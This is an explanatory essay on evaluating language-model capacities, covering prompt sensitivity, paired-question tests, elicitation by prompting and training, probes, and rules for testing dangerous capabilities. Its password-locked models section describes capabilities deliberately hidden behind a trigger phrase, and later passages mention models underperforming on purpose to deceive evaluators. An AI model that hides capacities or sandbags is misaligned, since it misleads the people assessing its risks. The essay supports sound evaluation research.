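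| List a few moves at a time | Finding the right moves from a given position, again and again |
| List every move for 13 or more disks in 64,000 tokens | Nothing useful, since the answer doesn't fit |
| River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three | At best, recognizing an impossible puzzle |

A model can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi and still list the moves wrongly, much as a person can explain long division and still make mistakes on a long problem. The Tower of Hanoi results support the claim that these models could not reliably carry out a well-known method for a few hundred moves without tools, but not the claim that they couldn't reason about the puzzle. Lawsen's program doesn't show that they could carry out the method by themselves.

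None of these versions properly tests whether a model was trying. The shorter chains of thought near the collapse might mean that the model gave up, or they might be a side effect of whatever made it fail. Budget forcing, in which software makes the model continue, could help to separate the two. Stopping early was the problem if a model with eight disks then succeeds, but not if it writes twice as much and makes the same errors. An evaluator should also count unfinished lists separately from illegal moves, because Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding outputs that aren't directed at the task would exclude only the unfinished lists.

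Failures of execution can also have different causes, which the design of *LEAD* (2026) can separate. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model has to write both its next move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but got the disks' new position wrong. The design also compares one long run with single moves in separate prompts. A model that does well on single moves but badly in the long run has trouble with the accumulated text rather than with the rule.

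### When is a limit on computation unfair?

Millière and Rathkopf treat limits on computation as an auxiliary factor, like the demands in the previous section. This is right when the claim is about whether a model can find an answer at all. If a model solves a geometry problem with 8,000 tokens of reasoning and fails with 500, then 500 tokens were too few. An evaluator making this kind of claim should raise the token budget until accuracy stops improving and report accuracy at each budget.

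When a claim is about long work, losing track partway through counts against the model. Suppose a company wants a model to update its stock records after 5,000 deliveries and sales. Each update is trivial, and the hard part is doing thousands of them without losing track. A model that loses track after 50 lacks the capacity the company needs, even if it can describe the procedure perfectly. If the company will let the model write a program for the job, the evaluator should allow one in the test as well.

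The reasoning budget should also match the model's intended use. A model that needs an hour to spot a dangerous drug combination may have the capacity to spot it, but a pharmacist with a customer at the counter needs to know what it can do in a few seconds.

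## What if the answer changes when the question is reworded?

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, even when it has plenty of room to write out its work. "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy" state the same fact, so a model that reasons from the facts should give the same answer whichever sentence it reads. Swapping one for the other is a perturbation, meaning a controlled change to a test question. Some perturbations change the correct answer, such as moving a sum from base 10 to base 9, but this one doesn't. If the model's answer changes anyway, something other than the facts has affected it.

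### Layout and phrasing in older models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of their prompts. One layout might capitalize labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", start a new line after each part, or number the options with Roman numerals. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a wider search with GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, extra worked examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the effect.

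These figures compare the best and worst of ten layouts, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. But even modest gaps can change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, it trailed by at least two points in another about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks while rewording the instructions, with about 200 checked paraphrases for most tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. That example is extreme because they picked the two wordings whose rankings agreed least, out of about 15,000 possible pairs of 175 wordings. Rankings also agreed much more across wordings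 on logical deduction than on letter games such as writing a word without a given letter.

### How much of this was bad marking?

Sclar and colleagues mostly took whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write one. Mizrahi and colleagues had the models write their answers, but on two of their three benchmarks they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

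Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the marking method contributes to changes in score when the instructions are reworded. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They marked the answers the traditional way where they could, and also had a second language model judge whether each written reply meant the same as the correct answer.

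On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the traditional method scored Gemma-2 between 25%, the same as guessing among four options, and 90%, depending on the instructions. When the second model marked Gemma-2's written replies, the average was 90%, and the standard deviation across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to half a point. The low scores therefore came from the marking. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give the bare letters A, B, C and D tiny probabilities, so their order means very little.

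Better marking also made rankings more stable. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the traditional program already recognized equivalent expressions, and the rankings were stable under both methods.

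Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than people believed. Their evidence supports this for average scores but less clearly for individual answers. Human markers checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under 12 versions of the instructions. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions overall, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain why answers changed between versions. Agreement across 12 versions is a strict standard, though. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would be right on all 12 only 54% of the time.

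### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show much the same contrast. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested four GPT models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of correct answers was at most 2.6 percentage points lower when each model was scored on its majority answer across several paraphrases instead of its answer to the original question. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored information about a user, reworded 50 of its items. On one kind of item, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of four items.

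*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then reworded the instructions three times. Depending on the rewording, 84% to 89% of the tasks kept their original label. Some of the other labels may have changed because of ordinary sampling variation rather than the new wording.

Larger models tend to be more consistent, according to *RoParQ* (2025), but are still not fully consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions and found that few kept their accuracy and very few improved. If rewording only added noise, about as many models should have gained accuracy as lost it. Models seem to do better on the original wording, perhaps because they saw it in training or because some paraphrases are less clear.

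### Jiang and Zhai's paired questions

A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its answers change, and Jiang and Zhai designed their ordering test to detect these changes. A program generates questions about people standing in a line, starting with 4 people, then 8, and so on up to 1,024. Each question gives one sentence about each pair of neighbours, in shuffled order, and the task is to determine whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The program then writes an equivalent version in which some sentences are reversed, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". There are 200 such pairs of questions for each length.

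Let R be the share of pairs on which the model gets both versions right, D the share on which it gets both wrong, and U the share on which it gets exactly one right. Then:

R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U/2

invariance = R + D

Invariance is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice, whether right or wrong. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 was right in both versions on 56.8% of pairs (R), in only one version on 32.7% (U), and in neither on 10.5% (D). Its mean accuracy was 56.8 + 32.7/2, or about 73.1%, and its invariance was 67.3%. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show that the model's answer changed between right and wrong on nearly a third of the pairs.

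Even separate scores for the two versions don't determine R, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions and 68.5% of the reworded ones right, which is compatible with any R between 46% and 68.5%. GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right on 32.9% of the pairs, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so its scores averaged over all lengths were 70% on the originals and 72% on the reworded versions.

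However, a high U doesn't prove that the wording affects a model's answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to 46% of the problems and guesses at random on the rest, whatever the wording. Its mean accuracy would be 73%, like GPT-4.1's, and its U would be 27%.

Jiang and Zhai therefore sent the original prompts a second time, unchanged. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when the prompt was identical and 87.9% of the time when it was reworded, so rewording made a difference. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer only 75.1% of the time on identical prompts and 67.1% on reworded ones, so most of its inconsistency arose without rewording. Jiang and Zhai warn that subtracting one figure from the other doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the model may also be less certain about the reworded version.

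They also separated the effects of the two changes that make up a rewording. Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also turning every sentence around lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

### From "in front of" to "left of"

Changing the vocabulary had larger effects. When "front" and "behind" became "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, mostly because of the bias towards "yes" described earlier. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%, which moved it from third to first among the six models.

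Training didn't reliably remove these effects. Jiang and Zhai trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on other relations, such as order of arrival, using correct answers as examples. It reached 100% accuracy on those relations, but its accuracy on front and behind barely changed. Reinforcement learning, which also excluded front and behind, raised its accuracy on them from 55.6% to 81.2%. Agreement between its answers to identical prompts rose from 64.8% to 93.7%, but agreement across wordings rose only from 57.3% to 73.3%.

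### More reasoning, and a failure at 2,048 names

The six models in the main test answered with little or no written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort and added a separate set of lines with 2,048 names. The table gives its accuracy on front and behind:

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 names | Reworded, 4 to 1,024 names | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names |
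|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Up to 1,024 names, even low effort gave a nearly perfect score. At 2,048 names, high effort gave 94% on the original version and 65% on the reworded one, and no answer ran out of space. The model gave the same answer to both versions 67% of the time. These figures imply that it was right only on the original version for about 31% of the problems and right only on the reworded version for about 2%. If the model had been guessing on hard problems, those two shares would have been roughly equal, so the reworded version was harder.

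Jiang and Zhai don't blame length alone, because the way they reworded the problems also changed. In this comparison, for lines of up to 1,024 names, the generator turned round a block of sentences at the back of the line, so in long lines the sentence about the person at the front almost always kept its original wording. At 2,048 names, it turned round each sentence with a probability of one half.

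This matters because of the shortcut described earlier, in which a model needs only the sentence about a person at the end of the line. A model that used it could have done well on the first arrangement and badly on the second. Some evidence suggests the first arrangement was easier. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% on it, but 74.9% when the turned sentences were spread evenly along the line. The near-perfect scores in the table may be inflated for the same reason.

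Getting both versions right doesn't prove that a model reasoned, either. An early problem generator listed the names in the order in which the people stood, and rewording the sentences left that cue in place. A Qwen model trained on those problems scored at least 99.9% on both versions, but only 62% and 66% when the names were shuffled.

The failures also don't show where a model went wrong. Jiang and Zhai borrow a distinction from cognitive science between reasoning *to* an interpretation (working out what a problem says) and reasoning *from* it to a conclusion. A model that answers wrongly may have misread "behind", or it may have read every sentence correctly and then lost track while drawing the conclusion.

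### The argument from brittleness

Critics often treat inconsistency of this kind as evidence that a model wasn't reasoning even when it was right. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model that could reason about a problem would answer equivalent versions of it alike.
2. This model does not.
3. So it was not reasoning.

The second premise needs checking before anyone relies on it. The marking has to accept differently phrased replies, the two versions of the question have to be equivalent, and the answers have to differ more than they would if the same prompt were repeated. GPT-4.1's answers to the ordering problems meet the last condition.

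The first premise is too strong, because a model that can reason may still make mistakes. Suppose a capable model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, an incapable one guesses at random, and each model's answers to the two versions are independent. The capable model gets exactly one version right 18% of the time and the incapable one 50% of the time, so an inconsistent pair favors the view that the model is incapable by about 2.8 to 1. Two wrong answers would favor it by 25 to 1. A single inconsistent pair is therefore modest evidence. Many such pairs are stronger evidence, and GPT-4.1's U of 32.7% at 1,024 names is far above 18%, although a capable model with a higher error rate could also produce it.

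The premises are also only about what the model can do, so they don't establish the conclusion about what it did on a particular occasion. GPT-5.4 could hardly have scored 94% on the original version at 2,048 names by guessing. Its failures on the second version are a reason to suspect that it used a shortcut, but a critic still has to say which shortcut would produce the successes.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a more careful version of this argument as part of a debate about whether language models have minds. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that the student cheated or had memorized reused questions. The argument concludes only that inconsistency should lower our confidence that the capacity is there, because it is no longer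 the best explanation of the successes. They accept this reasoning in principle but think critics of language models apply it too quickly, without ruling out other causes of failure such as tokenization.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people make similar predictable errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand a question. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake.

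The closest human parallel to a reworded prompt is the framing effect. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. Most people prefer the programme when they are told it will save 200 people, but prefer the gamble when they are told that 400 people will die under the programme, which is the same outcome. People's answers also depend on what a puzzle is about. Most people fail a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, but many more succeed at a puzzle with the same structure about who might be breaking a drinking-age rule.

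These cases refute the strict form of the first premise, unless we say that people can't reason. They don't show that a model's errors have the same cause as a person's. Someone who misses the mistake about Moses can usually say who built the ark when asked directly, which is separate evidence of what they know. An evaluator should look for the same kind of evidence in a model, for example by asking whether "Bob is behind Amy" means that Amy is in front of Bob.

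Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey the same human-like biases and draw a less forgiving lesson. They sort failures into three types:

- **Fundamental failures** arise from how models are built or trained and affect many tasks. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't infer that B is A.
- **Application-specific limitations** affect a particular field, such as predicting what other people believe.
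- **Robustness issues** are unstable results under small changes, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question.

Song and colleagues count cognitive biases as fundamental failures that show up as robustness issues. They trace these biases to human errors in the training text, to the order in which a transformer processes words, and to training on the preferences of biased human raters. Both papers can be right about the facts. In people and models alike, a bias can be a real fault in reasoning without showing that the capacity to reason is absent. Because the survey collects failures, it can't be used to estimate how often models fail, and much of its evidence comes from models that are now old.

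### A capacity with a narrower scope

A model may have a real capacity that covers fewer cases than its name suggests, which is a middle view between "it can reason" and "it was never reasoning". GPT-4.1 can put people in order when the line has no more than 128 names and the sentences say "in front of" and "behind". In those cases, its accuracy was at least 92.5% at every length in both versions. The claim doesn't extend to sentences that say "left" and "right".

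Grzankowski and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the specificity problem. Critics and defenders need to agree on how narrowly to define a capacity before they can say which failures count against it. Almost any error refutes the claim that a model has a very broadly defined capacity, but no error refutes the claim if an evaluator can keep narrowing the definition to the wordings that worked. In the extreme case, the "capacity" covers a single sentence, and a memorized answer would be enough to demonstrate it.

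One safeguard is to state the scope of the capacity first, then test it on new cases inside and outside that scope. For example, in Jiang and Zhai's experiments with invented words, Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1% right when the sentences said that one person was "more zorbic than" another, so it didn't need a familiar adjective. It did much worse with invented directions such as "vorpward of", getting only 54.6% right on the reworded versions, even though the prompt explained that "morpward of" was the opposite. A plausible explanation is that "more" and "less" already convey the order, while "vorpward" and "morpward" require the model to apply a rule it has just read. If so, the limit of its capacity involves learning a new pair of opposites, which an evaluator could test with other invented pairs.

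### Would people pass?

Jiang and Zhai's condition for competence allows no errors. Their main test has 1,800 pairs, or 3,600 questions for each model. A person who got 99.9% of such questions right would still have a 97% chance of making at least one mistake and failing, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

They take the word "competence" from Chomsky but, unlike him, don't excuse errors caused by distraction or limited memory. This strict standard may be right for a program that must handle every order a warehouse receives, but it is a poor test of whether a system can reason at all, because every human would fail it. In practice they rely less on the verdict than on the values of R, D and U at each length, which are more informative.

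A fairer requirement would be that rewording a question causes no more disagreement than asking it twice. GPT-4.1 fails, with 87.9% agreement across wordings and 96.4% on identical prompts. GPT-5.4 at medium effort comes close to passing for lines of up to 1,024 names, with 98.4% agreement across wordings and 98.8% on identical prompts, though these figures are for the easier arrangement of sentences. The requirement must also include accuracy, since a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent. When Jiang and Zhai disabled four small components of Qwen3-8B, its agreement across wordings rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy on both wordings fell.

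Researchers could apply the same requirement to people, although Jiang and Zhai did not test any. Researchers would have to wait before asking the reworded question, because people, unlike a model given a fresh prompt, might remember their first answer.

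## How can an evaluator tell a missing capacity from one that was not shown?

A model that fails a question in every wording tried may lack the capacity, or the evaluator may not have found the conditions that bring it out. Scores alone can't tell these cases apart. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a hidden capacity and a model without one can start from identical results. The evaluator has to change something and see whether the failure goes away, which researchers call elicitation. The mildest change is to the prompt, and the most drastic are to the network itself.

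### Better instructions and worked examples

Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, did much worse than it could when its prompt contained bad examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), researchers gave Codex 158 small programming problems. Each problem came after three solved examples with correct code, three with subtle bugs such as a loop that stops one step early, or no examples at all. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Codex had learned to continue text, so it tended to follow poor code with more poor code.

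The correct examples solved other problems, so they didn't give away the solution to the current one. The better results therefore show that Codex could write better code than it did after the buggy examples. A success like this is good evidence of capacity if the prompt doesn't supply the ability being tested and the evaluator didn't choose the prompt by looking at the test questions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about translating French words into English. An evaluator can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but shouldn't include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

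If a model still fails after the prompt is changed, that proves much less. The Codex researchers also tried telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs, and this helped only a little. An evaluator who had tried nothing else might have wrongly concluded that Codex couldn't do any better. Failures with many different prompts are stronger evidence, but they can't rule out that an untried prompt would work.

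### Supplying the result of an earlier step

Many tasks have several steps, and a model can fail the last one because it got an earlier one wrong. The evaluator can test for this by putting the correct earlier result in the prompt. For example, the evaluator can spell out "strawberry" before asking how many r's it contains.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, turn this idea into a measurement. They break a task into steps and record which earlier steps, or prerequisites, each one depends on. They then define two probabilities for a step:

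natural capability (NC) = P(success | no prerequisites supplied)

intrinsic capability (IC) = P(success | all prerequisites supplied correctly)

Suppose a model sees photographs of two price labels and must work out how much more one packet of rice costs per kilogram than the other. It reads each label correctly 60% of the time, independently, so it reads both correctly 36% of the time. When both readings are right, it calculates correctly 95% of the time, and otherwise it always fails. Its IC on the calculation is 0.95, but its NC is only 0.36 × 0.95, or about 0.34, because it usually misreads at least one label.

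Supplying the readings removes (IC − NC)/(1 − NC) of the errors, or about 92%. A second model that read every label correctly but got the calculation right only 34% of the time would have the same NC. Its IC would also be 0.34, so supplying the readings would remove none of its errors.

Hu and colleagues tested 12 models that accept images and video, on ten tasks with 46 steps in total. The averages below leave out steps that have no prerequisites:

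| Kind of step | NC | IC | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

The cognitive steps, which involve the most reasoning, had the lowest scores when the models worked unaided. When the models were given the correct results of the earlier steps, the cognitive steps came second, and more than half of the apparent reasoning failures disappeared.

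The step that causes a model's final failure can be different from the one it does worst. In one six-step task, accuracy was lowest on the fifth step, but supplying only the answer to the second step raised accuracy on the final step from 27% to 65%, which removed about 52% of the failures. Across the tasks, supplying the single most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them.

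These gains don't come entirely from correct information. Hu and colleagues also supplied wrong answers, picked at random from the possible ones. On the cognitive steps, 10 of the 12 models did better with these wrong answers than with no help. In one kind of long task, from the fourteenth step on, a wrong earlier result raised accuracy in choosing the next action by about 30 percentage points, as much as a correct one did. A supplied answer, even a wrong one, may show the model which sub-questions matter. An evaluator should therefore try supplying wrong answers as well as correct ones before concluding that a gain came from removing earlier errors.

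If the model succeeds when the evaluator supplies the prerequisite steps, it can do the tested step with the right inputs, but not necessarily the whole task. If it still fails, the problem is either in the tested step or in a prerequisite that the evaluator left off the list.

### Further training on a few examples

If no prompt works, the evaluator can train the model on some correct answers and test it again. The Codex researchers allowed for this in their definition of capability, which includes "possibly latent" capacity. They gave two conditions, either of which is enough to show that a model is capable of a task X:

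- Someone can get the model to do X with a better prompt, with training on much less data than it originally learned from, by altering the network, or by another technique that uses what is latent in the model without adding anything new.
- The model can do some other task Y, and we know that it needs to do X in order to do Y.

We can apply the first condition only if we can already tell whether a model is using a latent capacity or has gained a new one. Beth Barnes's 2021 LessWrong post *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, which repeats the definition, prompted a discussion of this problem. In one reply, the writer describes a model that does better at adding one-digit numbers after training on three-digit sums. The writer suggests that if the training was "minimal", it probably revealed what the model already knew, but admits to having no precise definition of minimal training.

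A commenter objected to the second condition. An evaluator who sees only answers can't know that a model needs X to do Y, because it may do Y another way. For example, a model that gives the right total for a restaurant bill might have added the prices, or it might have seen the same bill before. The respondent agreed that the condition needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model, and suggested that a model might use knowledge to plan without being able to report it, even after training, much as people can't put some of what they know into words. If so, a model that can't produce the answer after training may still have the knowledge.

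### Experiments with a known hidden capacity

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid capacities in models to test how well training could recover them. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password, placed before and after the question, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" An evaluator without the password would see only the weak answers, but the researchers knew how well each model could perform.

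They used models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password:

| What the evaluator had | What training recovered |
|---|---|
| Good solutions in programming or mathematics | Most of the hidden performance, often from a single example, and nearly all of it with more |
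| Good explanations of bugs | Much of it from few examples, but never all |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Solutions from a weaker model, Llama-7B | Only part of it on many tasks, however many examples |
| No solutions, but a way to mark answers | Most of it in programming and explaining bugs, but much less in mathematics |

The last row shows the results for reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the locked models imitated a model so weak that they hardly ever produced a right answer for reinforcement learning to reward. When the researchers trained a model to imitate random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered almost nothing.

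Worked examples in the prompt didn't always reveal what a model could do. The MMLU prompts included a correctly answered question, but the locked model still gave weak answers because the researchers had trained it to. Further training then recovered most of the missing performance.

Hidden capacities that arise by accident may be harder to recover. In their main experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the password into models that had already finished their general training. Changes made this late may be superficial and easy to undo. When they built the password into tiny models from the start, in a separate experiment, recovery took two to four times as many examples. They warn that their results apply less to ordinary failures of elicitation than to capacities hidden on purpose.

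### Does training reveal a capacity or teach one?

The main objection is that a model may succeed after training because the training taught it the task. Speaking Spanish after a course doesn't show that a person could speak it before. The researchers knew that the password-locked models already had the capacity, but an evaluator testing an ordinary model doesn't know whether it does, and so needs controls that limit or measure what the training could have taught.

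One control is to train on one subject and test on another. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model in both programming and mathematics, then trained it on good solutions in only one of them. This usually recovered as much performance as training on both. Programming solutions teach little competition mathematics, so training on them must mostly have revealed what the model could already do.

As another control, an evaluator can train the model on bad answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the models to do better, so the training itself must have weakened the lock slightly. The effect was much too small to explain the gains from training on good solutions.

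An evaluator can also limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. If each parameter is 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text, which leaves very little room to store a new skill.

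Donoway and colleagues measure how much the model learned from the examples. Just before the model trains on each example, they record how unexpected it finds the correct answer, in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 costs 5 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is then:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the n training answers, and L is the average loss on an answer to a new question after training.

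Suppose a model trains on four examples whose answers take 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and new answers take 1 bit each afterwards. Its EDL is the 8 bits for the training answers minus the 4 bits that four new answers would take, or 4 bits. A second model also improves from 5 bits to 1, but gradually, over 1,000 examples that average 3 bits. Its EDL is 3,000 − 1,000, or 2,000 bits. The first model probably had the capacity already, while the second probably had to learn it. If the answers are random coin flips, each takes 1 bit before and after training, so the EDL is zero however long the training lasts.

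A few bits can be enough when the model only has to learn what the evaluator wants. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already give all three kinds of reply, it can learn from one example which kind to use. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that when a model already has the capacity, a few bits in a single example are often enough to bring out much of its best performance.

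Teaching tends to look different when a task has many parts. If a task depends on ten facts and each example contains one of them at random, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. Its progress may speed up only as it sees the last few facts.

EDL can mislead when the model first has to learn a format such as "The answer is 12", because the early bits then measure format instead of skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The number of examples a model needs can also mislead. The MMLU models needed hundreds even though they had the capacity, perhaps because the correct letter among four gives a model much less information than a full solution does. The definition of EDL also sets no threshold in bits between revealing a capacity and teaching one.

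Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line by asking what the model could produce before training with a limited amount of effort. Even a very large gain may come from making a rare answer common. In reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original probabilities, the best possible result is:

log odds of a right answer after = log odds before + (difference in reward)/β

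The number β sets how strongly the training limits changes to the model. Suppose the model was right once in 1,000 attempts, so its log odds of being right were about −6.9. If a right answer earns 1 more point than a wrong one and β is 0.1, training adds 10 to the log odds. They become 3.1, which means the model is right 96% of the time. Li and Liu would call this elicitation if the budget allowed 1,000 attempts, since repeated sampling would probably have found a right answer before training. With a budget of ten attempts, the same gain would count as creating a capacity. Because the distinction depends on the budget, the evaluator should state the budget before training starts.

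### Looking inside the network

An evaluator with access to the network's internal numbers can look for the capacity there. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to read some property from those numbers, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain the information, but the network may not use it to answer.

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) change information inside a model and see whether its answer changes. Take the sentence "The chicken crosses the road". The researchers would alter the model's internal values until a probe for the subject's grammatical number read "plural", then let the model finish its calculation. If the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb, it should now prefer "cross". If they change something irrelevant, such as whether an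 extra phrase describes the chicken, the verb should stay the same. They define competence as the average agreement between the model's answers after such changes and the answers that the structure of the task requires.

They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller models, using tasks such as filling in the blank in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". These experiments tested the method on word meanings, so they provide little evidence about reasoning in current models.

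If changing a piece of information inside the network changes the answer in the expected way, and irrelevant changes don't affect it, that is strong evidence that the model uses the information. A negative result is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe can't read, or the change may damage something else. Later layers may also recover what was removed, as they often could when researchers removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers.

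Researchers can also find a working method inside a model that still answers wrongly, as they did in the small networks that learned modular addition. Such a finding is a good reason to keep trying to bring out the capacity, but evaluators still need right answers before they can claim that the model can do the task.

### When may an evaluator conclude that a capacity is absent?

A failed attempt to elicit a capacity is stronger evidence that the capacity is missing if the method usually works on models that have it. Evaluators can estimate how often it works by testing it on models built to hide a capacity, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Suppose a method recovers the capacity in 90% of these models and seems to find it in 5% of models that lack it. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely when the capacity is absent (95%) as when it is present (10%). An evaluator who started with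 a 50% chance that the capacity was present should lower it to about 10% after a failure. If the method recovers only 30% of hidden capacities, a failure is less than 1.4 times as likely when the capacity is absent, and the chance that it is present falls only to about 42%.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which makes any failure weaker evidence that the capacity is missing.

An evaluator can reasonably conclude that a capacity is absent when several conditions hold together. The model fails with varied prompts, and it still fails the tested step when the evaluator supplies the steps before it. Training on good examples doesn't help, although the same procedure recovers a similar capacity that someone deliberately hid in a comparable model. The model has enough attempts and enough room to work through the problem, and the scoring program can read its answers. No other single cause,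 such as a format that confuses the model every time, should explain all the failures.

Success after training can also be evidence that the model lacked the capacity before. If a model improves only after training on thousands of informative examples, and only on the kinds of problems they cover, it probably learned the task from them.

The evaluator should state in the conclusion how much they tried. "The model can't do this with any of 50 prompts or after training on 500 expert solutions" is much easier to support than "The model can't do this", and somebody else can check it and perhaps overturn it.

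It is hardest to show that a model lacks a capacity when people can't do the task well themselves. Nobody can write good solutions to train the model on, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on solutions from a weaker source often recovered only part of the hidden performance. Reinforcement learning can sometimes work instead, but only if the evaluator can recognise a right answer and the model occasionally produces one. Without good solutions or the conditions for reinforcement learning, the evaluator can report that elicitation failed but has little basis for saying that the model lacks the capacity.

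## Should capacity be judged by best or usual performance?

An evaluator who has not found a capacity can always try another prompt, a larger budget or a better harness. How far to go depends on how the result will be used. Someone who has to rule out a dangerous capacity needs to know the most a model can do, while someone who wants to hand work to a model needs to know how often it succeeds in ordinary use. To find out which of two models is stronger, an evaluator has to give both the same chance. The results of these approaches can differ widely. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day, and the benchmark's makers published both figures.

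### Ruling out a dangerous capacity

A criminal who wants a model to break into a company's network can try hundreds of prompts, add tools and keep the one attempt that works. A low score on a single plain prompt reveals little about what that person could achieve. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute therefore wants evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities with models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

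The European Union has similar rules. Developers can sign its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. Those that sign must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to bring out what a model can do. The techniques have to reduce two risks: that evaluators underestimate the model, and that the model deceives them, for example by doing badly on purpose. The Code suggests adapting the model's computation, harness and tools, as well as its prompts and training. At a minimum, the elicitation has to match two things:

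- what the people likely to misuse the model could do to bring out its abilities
- the tools and software that the model will have in its expected use

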